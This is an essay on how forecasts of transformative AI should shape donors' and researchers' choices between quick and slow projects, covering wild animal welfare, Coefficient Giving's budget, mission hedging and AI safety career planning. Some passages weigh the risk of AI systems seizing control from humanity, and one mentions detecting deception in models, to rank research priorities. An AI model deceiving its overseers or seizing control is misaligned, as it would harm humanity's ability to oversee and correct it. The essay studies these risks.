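A short draft posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 discussed the choice between quick and slow animal projects. Its author had heard several donors and advocates say that they now favoured projects with quicker results because of AI, and had done the same. But the author doubted that AI was decisive, because even to someone who ignores AI, stunning shrimps doesn't look much worse than projects that take ten or twenty years, so a donor might prefer it anyway.

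The draft contains an error in the other direction. The author thought few people would put the chance of no very significant change within ten years below 10%, and concluded that a slow project with more than five times the expected value of a quick one should still be chosen. By the 1/S(T) rule, a 10% chance means the slow project must be ten times as good, if the change would make it worthless and the quick project loses nothing. Five times would be enough if the slow project kept about 11% of its value after the change, or if the quick one had only an even chance of paying off in time.

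The draft's more important point is that a slow project needs many things to go right for many years. For WAI these include steady funding, political stability, and governments that still care about nature and can influence it. If one such condition has a 95% chance of holding each year, it has a 46% chance of holding for fifteen years in a row (0.95^15). The chance that two independent conditions both hold for that long is 21%, and for five it is 2%. Even if each of the five had a 99% chance each year, the chance that all of them hold for fifteen years would be only 47%.

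The table combines a single 95% condition with the chance that transformative AI has not arrived within fifteen years. This assumes that the slow project is worthless if the condition fails or transformative AI arrives within that time, and that the quick project loses nothing.

| AI forecast | Chance that AI has not arrived | Chance that the other condition has also held | Times as good the slow project must be |
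|---|---|---|---|
| No risk from AI | 1.00 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| Slow forecaster | 0.76 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| Equal weights | 0.41 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 75% on the fast forecaster | 0.23 | 0.11 | 9.4 |
| Fast forecaster | 0.05 | 0.02 | 43 |

AI is therefore only one part of the discount on a slow project. Averaged over the fifteen years, it adds a yearly risk of about 2% on the slow forecast, 6% with equal weights and 18% on the fast forecast, compared with 5% from the other risks. If a donor gave up slow projects because of AI, a longer AI timeline isn't enough reason to return to them, since the other risks alone can more than double the bar a project must clear. A donor who never discounted for those risks probably overvalued slow projects even before considering AI.

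Multiplying the probabilities can also exaggerate the danger. A recession might cut donations and unsettle politics at the same time, so the conditions are not fully independent, and the chance that all of them hold is higher than the product. A project can also survive a bad year, as Wild Animal Initiative has. Open Philanthropy used to supply more than half of its budget but no longer funds wild animal welfare, a withdrawal the group called "a pretty big shock to our movement". Yet in late 2025 the group was only $267,000 short of its $4.1 million target for 2026, which was higher than its 2025 budget.

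### The wish to make a difference

The draft's author suspects that many donors prefer quick projects partly because they dislike the thought of having achieved nothing. They may refuse to support something with a 5% chance of success even when they accept that its expected value is higher. Philosophers call this difference-making risk aversion. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that it conflicts with benevolence, which they define as wanting the world to be better, whoever makes it so.

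One of their examples fits the choice between early and late AI well. Suppose the two are equally likely, and that without the donor's help, animals' lives will be worth 10 units if AI comes early and nothing if it comes late. A quick project adds 10 units in either case, for a total of 20 if AI is early and 10 if it is late. A slow project adds nothing if AI is early and 21 units if it is late, for totals of 10 and 21. Both projects give a 50% chance of 10 units, but the other possible outcome is 21 units with the slow project and 20 with the quick one. Someone who cares only about how well animals live should therefore choose the slow project, even though it has a 50% chance of making no difference.

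The slow project works as a hedge in this example because it helps in the worse of the two worlds, the one where AI arrives late. If early AI expanded factory farming instead, animals would be worse off in the world where AI arrives early. The slow project would add nothing in that world, so a cautious donor would have a good reason to prefer the quick one.

Greaves and her co-authors also warn that a group of people can defeat their own aims if each insists on making a difference. Suppose a hundred donors each turn down a different project with a 5% chance of success. If the projects are independent, about five would have succeeded, and the chance that at least one would is over 99%. But slow animal projects are not independent, because if early AI ruins one, it will probably ruin many others. Spreading money among them therefore doesn't remove the risk that they all fail together.

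Stunning shrimps is also an odd choice for someone who strongly wants to be sure of achieving something. Animal Charity Evaluators could not rule out that shrimps feel no pain, in which case stunning them would do no good, even at 10,000 shrimps per dollar.

### Keeping a small field alive

Wild animal welfare has so few organisations that a handful of donors could end the field by withdrawing. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Why Wild Animals?* estimates that charities focused mainly on wild animals receive less than $10 million a year worldwide, compared with $200 million for farmed animals. Wild Animal Initiative (WAI) accounts for most of the combined budget of the organisations covered in *Five Wild Animal Welfare Organizations estimate $3-8M in room for additional funding* (2026), which Tristan Katz coordinated for Rethink Priorities. If WAI closed, its grants would stop, and the young researchers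 it supports would have to find other subjects.

The draft's author thinks it is worth setting aside a little money to prevent this, even if there is only a 10% chance that WAI's approach will still be relevant over the next twenty years. Suppose $1 million a year for five years would keep the core of the field together, and rebuilding it from nothing would cost an extra $15 million, about four years of WAI's budget. Donors will want the field in 2031 only if transformative AI has not arrived by then. With equal weights on the two forecasters, the chance of that is 56%, so spending $5 million now saves $8.4 million on average. The spending pays for itself as long as the chance is above a third, which remains true with up to about 80% of the weight on the fast forecaster.

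A donor who gives the fast forecaster more weight than that might still want to pay, because the calculation leaves out the animals. WAI took six years to get this far, and a field that had to start again in 2031 might take as long to catch up. But if other donors would keep WAI going anyway, her $5 million saves much less.

The draft also raises a concern about counting the same benefit twice. A donor who valued WAI by imagining that someone will expand it if AI is late has already included the value of keeping that choice open, and shouldn't add it again. If she valued only the research that this year's grants will produce, her estimate leaves out the value of keeping the choice open.

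## How large funders divide their money

The $4.1 million that Wild Animal Initiative wanted for 2026 is about 0.2% of what Coefficient Giving expects to give away that year. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. A funder as large as Coefficient can prepare for both the early and the late arrival of transformative AI, so its budget is some of the best evidence of how people who take both possibilities seriously divide their money.

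### What Coefficient Giving pays for

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% above the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). It is on track to give $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

Coefficient Giving's grants for technical research on AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. A broader total, which includes security and building up the field, rose from $168 million to $351 million, and Coefficient Giving expects it to pass $1 billion in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). One of its AI teams, led by Claire Zabel, plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the others divide their work by subject and hedge across timelines.

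Spending on global health has grown about as quickly. Coefficient had planned to give $175 million in 2026 to programmes that GiveWell recommends. In July it raised this to $1 billion, which it called a one-off surge. Four months later, Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced a further $3.5 billion, including $2 billion for malaria. By the end of November, however, Coefficient had funded only about $373 million of GiveWell's recommendations for the year.

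In September, Coefficient Giving (2026) also launched the $165 million Health Aid Transition Fund. The fund helps poorer countries decide which donor-funded health programmes to keep after international aid fell by more than 20% in 2025. A separate $120 million Abundance and Growth Fund aims to speed up economic growth.

So Coefficient has not cut health funding to pay for its AI work. It could expand both because its main donor, Good Ventures, had more money. In December, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that Good Ventures' available assets had grown by roughly 50% since the end of 2023. A funder with a fixed budget would have had to choose which to expand.

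### Worldviews and funding bars

Coefficient starts by dividing its money among the worldviews it finds plausible, instead of giving everything to the one whose projects have the highest estimated value. It calls this worldview diversification. A worldview is a set of beliefs about whose interests count and what kind of evidence to trust. Depending on the worldview, the priority might be proven help for people alive today, helping farm animals, or preventing catastrophes that would affect all future generations.

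The funder then tries to equalise marginal returns, so that the last dollar does as much good in one programme as in any other. Suppose vaccination saves a year of healthy life for every extra $120, and bed nets do so for every extra $80. Moving $1 million from vaccination to bed nets then gains about 4,200 healthy years. The gain shrinks as the nets reach less needy places, and the funder stops moving money when an extra healthy year costs the same in both programmes.

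To apply this rule, Coefficient sets a bar that every health grant has to clear. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) reports that Coefficient halved the bar, so a grant can now cost up to $100 per healthy year of life saved, instead of about $50. GiveWell also lowered its bar, from eight times its benchmark to six, according to *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Coefficient's new bar is roughly 4.5 on GiveWell's scale. If both bars are accurate, the last dollar GiveWell spends still does about a third more good than the last dollar of Coefficient's own health grants, which is a reason to send GiveWell more money.

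To decide how much to spend on AI with this method, a funder must first judge how many healthy years a slightly lower risk of catastrophe is worth. Berger writes that Coefficient equalises returns within causes and only "sometimes" across them. The health budget therefore depends largely on a moral view about people alive today, rather than on a forecast that AI will arrive late. The health budget still works as a hedge because its programmes stay useful if AI arrives late and much of the AI spending proves premature.

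Coefficient's leaders disagree about how much extra diversification is worth. Berger thinks GiveWell's grants add a little, because they are safer and better supported by evidence than Coefficient's own research and policy grants. Otis Reid, who leads the health and wellbeing work, thinks the funding bars already account for this.

### Why Berger came to expect fast progress

Berger worked mostly on global health and was at first sceptical that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. He writes that he began each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down, and each year it didn't. By March 2026, continued fast progress increasingly looked to him "like the default path". He was struck that people who expected transformative AI soon had predicted recent events much better than he had.

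He concedes in a footnote that bubbles also form when people expect a trend to continue because it has continued so far. He changed his mind about the speed of progress, which only partly determines when AI will transform the world, and he gives no date for that transformation. According to the July announcement, he and Reid have different timelines, so Coefficient's budget is not based on a single survival probability.

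Berger's own examples show how long good grants can take to produce results. Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that now trains around 100 AI safety researchers at a time. It also began supporting campaigners for more housing in the 2010s, and one of their biggest wins, a California law, came in 2025. If the two forecasters get equal weight, a new grant that needs ten years to produce results has about a 48% chance of doing so before transformative AI arrives. On the fast forecast, the chance is one in eight.

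Expecting early AI also changes how quickly Coefficient spends its health money. In its July announcement, Coefficient argued that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that global health needs less help. That favors spending a fixed health budget sooner, as Cook found with a model in 2022. But Coefficient called this a secondary factor, and Reid's reasons for faster spending in November don't include it.

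The health side also has a small hedge against early AI. fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026) lists a call from Coefficient for projects that would improve health and incomes in a world reshaped by transformative AI. The call offers $10–30 million in total, which is 1–3% of the 2026 commitment to GiveWell.

### A rough split by payoff horizon

Large funders do not publish how much of their money depends on AI arriving early or late. An outsider has to sort the grants by how long they will take to produce results, and the public list of grants is incomplete. A commenter on Jacco's *Historical EA funding data* (2025) thought Coefficient's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. The table uses announced totals instead, though they cover different periods and some include other donors' money. In the table, "long" means more than ten years.

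| Commitment | Amount | Sorted by when the work reaches people | Sorted by when they get most of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and field-building, 2026 | $1,000 million | Depends on AI | Depends on AI |
| GiveWell's recommendations, 2026 | $1,000 million | Short | Long |
| Health Aid Transition Fund | $165 million | Short | Long |
| Biosecurity, 2026 to September | $150 million | Long | Long |
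| Abundance and Growth Fund | $120 million | Long | Long |
| **Share with a long horizon** | | **11%** | **59%** |

Most of the difference comes from GiveWell. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029* (2026) describes a $276 million grant for 92 million bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient Giving (2026) is paying $212 million of it. GiveWell expects the nets to prevent 67,000 deaths, or about $4,100 per death prevented. The payoff horizon is at most three years if the benefit is counted as deaths prevented. But if it is counted as years of life gained, about 80% of the benefit to a two-year-old who is saved in 2028 and lives to 65 comes after 2040.

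The 11% is the better number for judging a hedge, because the child is still alive when AI arrives. She would lose her later years only in a catastrophe, so the value of the grant doesn't depend on AI arriving late. The value of funding a vaccine that is still in the laboratory does depend on that. For example, Good Ventures lists a new malaria vaccine that could reach large trials by 2030, so few children outside the trials would receive it before then.

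The AI row is just as hard to classify. The head of Coefficient's AI and biosecurity grants thinks most of this work is worth doing even under long timelines. If half of the AI money counts as useful in late scenarios, the shares rise to 32% and 79%. Coefficient can therefore appear to have bet everything on early AI or to have hedged well, depending on how its grants are classified.

### The Gates Foundation and the new AI fortunes

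The Gates Foundation plans to spend $9 billion in 2026 and to close in 2045, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026). *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the foundation will put at least $1 billion over two years, about 6% of its spending, into AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, expects the figure to grow but told Bishop that AI can't make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

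A closing date commits a foundation to a schedule regardless of when transformative AI arrives. If the Gates Foundation spends the same amount each year until the end of 2045, it will spend 85% of the money before transformative AI arrives under the slow forecast, 23% under the fast forecast, and 54% if the forecasts are weighted equally. With equal weights, there is also about a 37% chance that the foundation will close before transformative AI arrives. Other donors would then have to take over any work that was still needed.

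The OpenAI Foundation has far more money on paper. In May 2026, Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* valued the foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion. The foundation has pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of the year, according to the political theorist Rob Reich in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a conversation with Berger. That is less than half a percent of the stake. Berger suspects that the foundation will eventually become a private foundation, which American law requires to pay out 5% a year. At the May valuation, that would be $11 billion a year, more than the Gates Foundation spends. But OpenAI might not go public until 2027, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026), and until then the foundation will find it hard to turn its stake into cash.

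Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and IHP's *The new global health philanthropists are in a hurry to do good* (2026) expects much of it to go to global health. In September, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the company's first public sale of shares could value it at $2 trillion. The value of the pledges will depend on the share price.

Ransohoff estimated that the two companies would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10% of that a year, they would give $37 billion, about four times the Gates Foundation's budget. Reich doubts they will give that much, because wealthy Americans have tended to give only 1–1.5% a year, which would be $4–6 billion. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* also questions whether founders and employees will keep pledges they made before going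 public.

### Fortunes that shrink when AI is late

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that the independent groups that check AI companies increasingly depend on those companies' valuations. Donors who care about late arrival face a similar problem if they hold AI shares. These shares are expensive because investors expect enormous profits, so a stall or a bust would leave the donors with the least to give when slow projects were most useful.

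The link between share prices and AI timelines is imperfect. An AI company could make large profits for decades by selling useful tools that never transform the world, especially if capable AI spreads slowly. The early arrival of transformative AI could also ruin shareholders if a government took over the companies.

Coefficient Giving expects new donors to arrive, so it wants to spend more now, while good projects are still cheap, and give charities time to grow. Its *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes this future funding as the product of three very uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share donors will give away soon, and the share of those gifts going to health and wellbeing. If each could be half or double the best guess, the total could be anywhere from an eighth of the best guess to eight times it. Coefficient thinks the total is as likely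 to be much larger than expected as it is to be low or zero.

Even if those chances are equal, the uncertainty is a reason to keep some money for later. Suppose Good Ventures has $2 billion for two periods, and the good done in each period grows with the square root of what all donors spend. If no other money comes, it should spend $1 billion in each period. If others will certainly bring $2 billion in the second period, it should spend all its own money in the first. If others are equally likely to bring $2 billion or nothing, it should spend about $1.27 billion in the first period. That is less than the $1.5 billion it should spend if others will certainly bring $1 billion, which is the same amount on average. Good Ventures should hold back still more if the other money is most likely to disappear in worlds where transformative AI arrives late and poor countries go on needing help.

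### Selling AI shares or keeping them

A donor can remove much of this risk by selling AI shares and buying something else. Berger notes that American donors pay no capital gains tax if they instead give shares that have risen in value to a charity, which can then sell them.

Mission hedging, the opposite strategy, means holding assets that rise in value when the problem you work on gets worse, so that you have the most money when you most need it. For example, a climate charity might hold oil shares, and a donor to AI safety might hold AI shares.

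Suppose a foundation has AI shares worth $10 billion. They will be worth $16 billion if transformative AI comes early and $4 billion if it comes late, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If the foundation sells the shares now, it will have $10 billion either way. The last two columns of the table give the expected good, in billions of units.

| Foundation's work | Good per dollar if AI is early | Good per dollar if AI is late | Keep the shares | Sell them |
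|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term development | 1 | 2 | 12 | 15 |
| AI safety | 3 | 1 | 26 | 20 |

The development foundation does 25% more good by selling, and the AI safety foundation does 30% more by keeping its shares. In this example the shares are fairly priced, so the choice depends only on whether a dollar does more good in early or late worlds. If the shares are overpriced and would be worth only $2 billion in the late case, keeping them does more good than selling only if a dollar does at least a third more good in early worlds.

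The case for mission hedging has weakened as AI fortunes have grown. If AI comes early, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders will have vast sums, so one more dollar for AI safety may do much less good than the table assumes. AI safety donors as a group already hold a very large mission hedge. AI shares also help only if they rise soon enough for someone to spend the money before AI arrives, and even a rich foundation needs time to hire researchers.

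A narrow set of volatile shares also typically grows more slowly than a broad portfolio with the same average return, because a 50% loss takes a 100% gain to recover from. Suppose the world stock market typically grows by 5% a year with a volatility of 15%. AI shares with the same average return but twice the volatility would typically grow by only about 1.6% a year, turning a dollar into $1.38 after twenty years, compared with $2.65 in the world market. A few enormous gains keep the average the same, but a donor whose later dollars do less good than the first ones can't rely on those gains.

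In October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it would normally give any equity from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies straight to the Against Malaria Foundation instead of keeping it. According to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the aim is to keep Coefficient's work on AI policy credibly independent. The charity will probably receive the most money for bed nets if AI companies do well, whereas a hedge for malaria work would pay more if they did badly. The charity could reduce this exposure by selling the shares once a market for them exists.

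### Giving now or investing to give later

A donor who sells her AI shares still has to decide when to give the money away. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, a dollar grows to $2.08 in fifteen years. If transformative AI would make the gift useless, its expected value is $2.08 × S(15), where S(15) is the probability that such AI has not arrived by then. That is $0.10 on the fast forecast, $0.85 with equal weights and $1.58 on the slow one. Investing beats giving a dollar today only if she puts less than about 39% of the weight on the fast forecast. If money keeps 30% of its usefulness after AI arrives, the equal-weights figure rises to $1.22 and waiting looks better than giving now.

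The amount of good a dollar can do also changes. When Coefficient halved its bar, it began accepting grants that do half as much good per dollar. Another halving would cancel about fourteen years of returns at 5% and cut the slow forecaster's $1.58 to $0.79. But the first halving only returned the bar to its 2022–23 level, and the bar could rise again if the new donors never appear.

The usual argument for giving now is that transformative AI may arrive early. In his conversation with Berger, Reich argues that if a world of abundance is ten or twenty years away, fewer causes may then need philanthropy. He thinks people who made their money from AI should act on their beliefs about it and spend quickly. Donors also have to fund AI safety before transformative AI arrives. On the other hand, investments might rise sharply as AI advances, and a donor who still had money then could influence who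 shares in the new wealth. Waiting would work only if markets and property rights survived the change and donors found a way to help in time.

If transformative AI arrives late, donors have a good reason to delay some gifts, because their investments have longer to grow, they can learn which programmes work, and malaria and poverty will probably still need money. But late arrival is a bad reason to delay a project that needs ten years to build a field, or work to prevent childhood lead exposure, where each year's delay harms children whom later gifts can't help. A donor whose fortune is in AI shares has another reason to fund such projects early, since she might not be able to afford them if AI is late.

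Many donors use a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them a tax deduction immediately and lets them choose charities later. American donor-advised funds hold over $300 billion, and donors pay out about a quarter of that each year, according to Fortune (2026). Berger thinks the delay is a moderate problem, since private foundations typically pay out only about 5% a year. Reich replies that some donors leave money in their accounts for a lifetime, which the average payout rate for these funds doesn't show, and that the companies running the accounts earn fees for as long as the money stays.

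The account's investments matter as much as how long the donor waits. If she leaves the money in AI shares, she has postponed her giving but is still betting on early AI. If she sells them on the first day, the people she could have helped sooner still lose out, but a crash in AI shares would do much less damage to the schools she might want to fund in 2040.

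## Short- and long-timeline work within AI safety

People who work on AI risk face the same choice as donors, but most of them are deciding how to spend their working years. A researcher who advises an AI company on how to test its next model might prevent a mistake within weeks. Someone who begins a five-year doctorate in 2027 will finish around the start of 2032. If the fast and slow forecasters are weighted equally, the chance that transformative AI will have arrived by then is 44%.

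In *Broad Timelines*, Ord lists other work that can be very valuable, but only after several years: founding a research field, an organisation or a movement, writing a book, doing foundational research, changing careers, rising through the ranks of a government, or training promising students. He accepts that quicker options would achieve more than most of these over the next three years. But he recalls that Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give more to charity, began in 2009 with only him and the philosopher Will MacAskill, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field he called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Both examples are successes, though, and many other movements and fields that people tried to start in those years failed.

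### Probability times leverage

Cotton-Barratt's rule is that people should weight a scenario in their plans by its probability multiplied by its leverage, meaning how much good a unit of effort would do if that scenario happened.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that transformative AI will come within three years and a 70% chance that it will come later. A year of her work would cut the risk of catastrophe by three in a million in the early scenario, but by only one in a million in the late one, because many more people would be working on the problem by then. The early scenario gets a weight of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and the late one gets 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so she should put more effort into the early scenario even though it is less likely. With the same square-root returns as in the example of the schools and the medicine, she should spend about 62% of her time on it. If her work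 reduced risk less than 2.3 times as much in the early scenario as in the late one, she should spend most of her time on the late one.

Forethought points out that preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, does more good if the future without one is better. The leverage of such work is therefore the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. Work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing a coup by people who control powerful AI, is useful only if there is no takeover, so its leverage is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

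This can reverse the researcher's decision. If the future is worth 40% more in the late scenario, that scenario's weight rises from 0.7 to 0.98, and she should spend slightly more than half her time on it.

### Greenblatt's case for early scenarios

In his reply to *Broad Timelines*, Greenblatt agrees that timelines are uncertain but says most people should still focus on the case where AI arrives early. Like Ord, he points out that few people are working on the problem now. If AI takes longer, world leaders and many others will probably join in, and existing projects will have had time to succeed.

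Early scenarios are also easier to plan for. We know which companies are ahead, roughly how they build their models, and who governs the countries they are in. A researcher planning for 2040 has to guess all of this. Greenblatt adds that people think more clearly about a concrete, near-term situation than about a distant one.

He also thinks early scenarios are more dangerous, and that most kinds of work do more good where the danger is greater. But if a catastrophe were almost certain in some scenario, one more researcher would hardly change the odds. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that he has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if a company builds it in 2027. If he is right, the extra danger of a 2027 arrival strengthens the case for delaying it more than the case for research that assumes it will happen on schedule. Early scenarios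 may also be safer than they look. Forethought notes that today's models come to understand human values well because they learn from human writing, and that their successors might not. It still expects the overall risk of takeover to be lower if AI comes later.

Greenblatt's last argument, that work on early scenarios usually remains useful in later ones, is more convincing for skills than for results. Someone who learns to run careful experiments on current models can use that skill on later ones, but a method that detects deception in one kind of model might be useless by 2035 if companies have switched to a different kind.

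### The case for later scenarios

A field with more time can grow. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community, which includes many people who work on AI risk, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, it would be two to six times larger in 2035 than in 2027. This strengthens the case for focusing on later scenarios less than it seems to, because each person matters less in a larger field. Only people who cause the growth, by training students or founding an organisation that hires them, benefit from it.

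Some projects make sense only if there is time for them. Forethought's examples include outreach to high-school students, building a community of AI safety researchers in China, and supporting candidates for state office who might later reach Congress. Forethought also expects a slower take-off if AI is late, which might include a period when AI systems can do a researcher's work and people can still control them. A funder could then pay for thousands of these systems at once, without having to recruit and train people.

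The main drawback is that AI safety researchers would probably have less influence over whoever builds the AI. Many now work at or with the leading companies. They would find it harder to reach the people in charge of a government project, especially if that government were China's.

Forethought concludes that the best scenario to plan for depends on the work and on what a person can offer. To prevent a takeover, people with the right knowledge who can start immediately should concentrate on AI that arrives in the next few years. Donors should concentrate on dates closer to 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before 2028. For improving the future in other ways, Forethought tentatively recommends planning for AI that arrives more than ten years from now. Greenblatt disagrees with this last recommendation, though he is very unsure and calls it the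 counterargument he has most sympathy for.

### How much the future is worth on each timeline

Forethought also estimated the value of a future without takeover. Its estimate is 30–50% higher if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if that happens by 2027, and 55–90% higher than if it happens by 2045. Setting aside how likely each scenario is, a researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore prefer to work on the 2027 scenario only if she could cut the risk there by 1.3 to 1.5 points.

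The estimate assumes that almost all the value lies in futures close to the best possible one, and that people reach such a future only if several things go right. Two Forethought researchers, Mia and Will, each guessed the probabilities. Each probability is conditional on the rows above it.

| What has to go right | Mia: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | Will: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly all the world's resources | 76 / 80 / 75% | 80.1 / 86.5 / 80.1% |
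| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97 / 96 / 95% | 98.5 / 97 / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57 / 65 / 55% | 16 / 19.5 / 13.7% |
| Those people reflect well and bargain successfully with others | 50 / 55 / 40% | 34.5 / 41.6 / 40.1% |
| All of these, as published | 21 / 27 / 14% | 4.4 / 6.8 / 4.3% |

The first row depends on which country gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that it could dominate the others. Mia gives China a 10% chance of this if AI comes by 2027, 30% by 2035 and 50% by 2045. The chances for the United States fall from 85% to 55% and then 35%. If China wins, she thinks there is about a 50% chance that a tiny group ends up in control. If the United States wins, she puts the risk of a coup at 22% in the earliest scenario, when AI would improve fastest and the country would be least prepared,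 and at 7% in the latest. The total risk for 2027 is therefore 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%. Most of that comes from a possible American coup, but by 2045 most of the risk comes from China.

Forethought names authoritarian influence as the main reason the future looks worse on long timelines, and concentration of power as the main reason it looks worse on short ones. But the first row alone makes 2035 only 5–8% better than either of the other dates. Most of the difference comes from the third and fourth rows, which are harder to defend. Will's estimate falls from 19.5% to 13.7% partly because he believes Chinese dominance would leave power concentrated even if more than 20 people shared it. Mia's falls from 55% to 40% partly because she worries that AI will spread persuasive but harmful ideologies. She calls her numbers in these rows "illegible guesses".

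The top of the 55–90% range also looks too high. Multiplying Mia's four figures for 2045 gives about 16%, not 14%, so on her numbers the future would be worth about 75% more in the 2035 scenario, not 93% more. If the fourth row were also 55% for 2045, as it is for 2035, the difference would shrink to 27%.

Forethought isn't very confident in the ranking either. Mia and Will had expected the future to look best on long timelines, and they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines first. The numbers are too weak to base a career choice on, but they do show that comparing only the risk of takeover across timelines leaves out something that could matter as much.

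### A student choosing a degree

Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* (2026), an essay in a newsletter from Coefficient Giving, applies the idea of leverage to a student considering a master's in public policy. She would study in 2027 and 2028, then be 40% more effective each year through 2036 than if she had started an entry-level policy job now. After 2036, the rest of her experience would matter more than the degree.

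The essay asks when people will make the most important decisions about AI, because many of those decisions will come after powerful AI arrives. Greenblatt, whose forecasts the essay largely adopts, gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. But he thought only 15% of what the essay calls "decision importance" lay before 2029, and 40% lay after 2036. The essay then assumes that, compared with the years 2029 to 2036, a person has three times as much leverage before 2029 and a third as much after 2036.

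| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Weight, rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without leverage, taking the degree scores slightly higher than starting work now. A student who starts work now scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 by the end of 2036. One who takes the degree scores nothing for the first period and 1.4 × 45 = 63 for the others, because the degree raises her effectiveness by 40%. With leverage, starting work now scores 87 and taking the degree scores 61. The degree would have to double her effectiveness for the two options to be equally good.

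The multiplier of three came from answers to a slightly different question in Coefficient's 2024 internal survey, and Multiplier warns that it could be completely wrong. But the conclusion would hold with a much smaller multiplier, since the degree is the worse choice if leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times as high as afterwards.

A more doubtful assumption is that the student can get a useful job immediately. If she spent a year looking for one, starting work would score about 65, barely more than the degree. The calculation also counts her work only towards decisions made while she is doing it. A law she helps to draft in 2028 could still matter in 2034, which is another reason to start early.

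By this reckoning, research aimed at late scenarios is a worse choice than the degree. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2029, the student can use her training in whatever situation she finds, but a researcher has to guess that situation in advance. The essay's author is on leave from a master's programme and probably won't go back, but doesn't advise everyone against doing one. The author also suspects the AI safety field already divides its effort in roughly the proportions these weights imply.

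### The cost of being wrong in public

Ord shares Cotton-Barratt's worry that people who name a year for transformative AI will lose their audience if that year passes without it. Academics who name a year may mean the median of a distribution, but he thinks most listeners hear a date after which they can start complaining. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, and many news outlets reported the scenario as a firm prediction. The AI Futures Project later added a note explaining that 2027 had been the most likely single year and that the median forecasts were somewhat later.

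Such explanations rarely reach as many people as the original date. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives something a 27% chance of happening by 2028, as Kokotajlo did in early 2026, will see the date pass without it almost three times out of four. The damage also affects people who never named a year, because the public tends to treat everyone who warns about AI as one group.

Assessments of AI 2027's accuracy can change quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. An interested reader could follow these revisions, but a member of Congress who remembers only the title will judge the scenario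 by what has happened by January 2028.

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposed something like a collective "stop loss" order, which is an investor's instruction to sell a share if it falls too far. Under this proposal, people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 felt basically the same as in June 2025. Valentine suspected that they would otherwise keep saying AGI was just around the corner. It is fair to set this test in advance, though it would be fairer with a definition of "basically the same". An unchanged 2028 already looks unlikely, given how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic. The test would be harder to apply if AI had solved more famous problems in mathematics by 2028 but most people's lives had changed little.

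Living as though only two years remain is also hard on people. *A defence of slowness at the end of the world* says its author can keep up that state of mind for minutes or hours before slipping back into ordinary life. If transformative AI arrives in two years, someone who works 60 hours a week and then burns out will have done 50% more work than a colleague who works 40. If it arrives in ten years and the first person never returns to the field, they will have done 70% less. Ord suggests, among other things, spending less time on the daily news about which company is ahead.

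Compromises with the people now in power are a similar gamble. A group might stay silent about one party's other policies to get a meeting at the White House, or soften its criticism of an AI company to keep working with its staff. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, that access could be very valuable. If it arrives in 2035, other people will probably be in charge, and the group will still have a reputation for going along with their predecessors. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* complained that companies such as Anthropic use the possibility of early AI to justify building it themselves. The companies reason that if AI is coming anyway, safety-minded people should be leading its development, but by advancing the technology they also make early AI more likely.

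### What the November forecasts change

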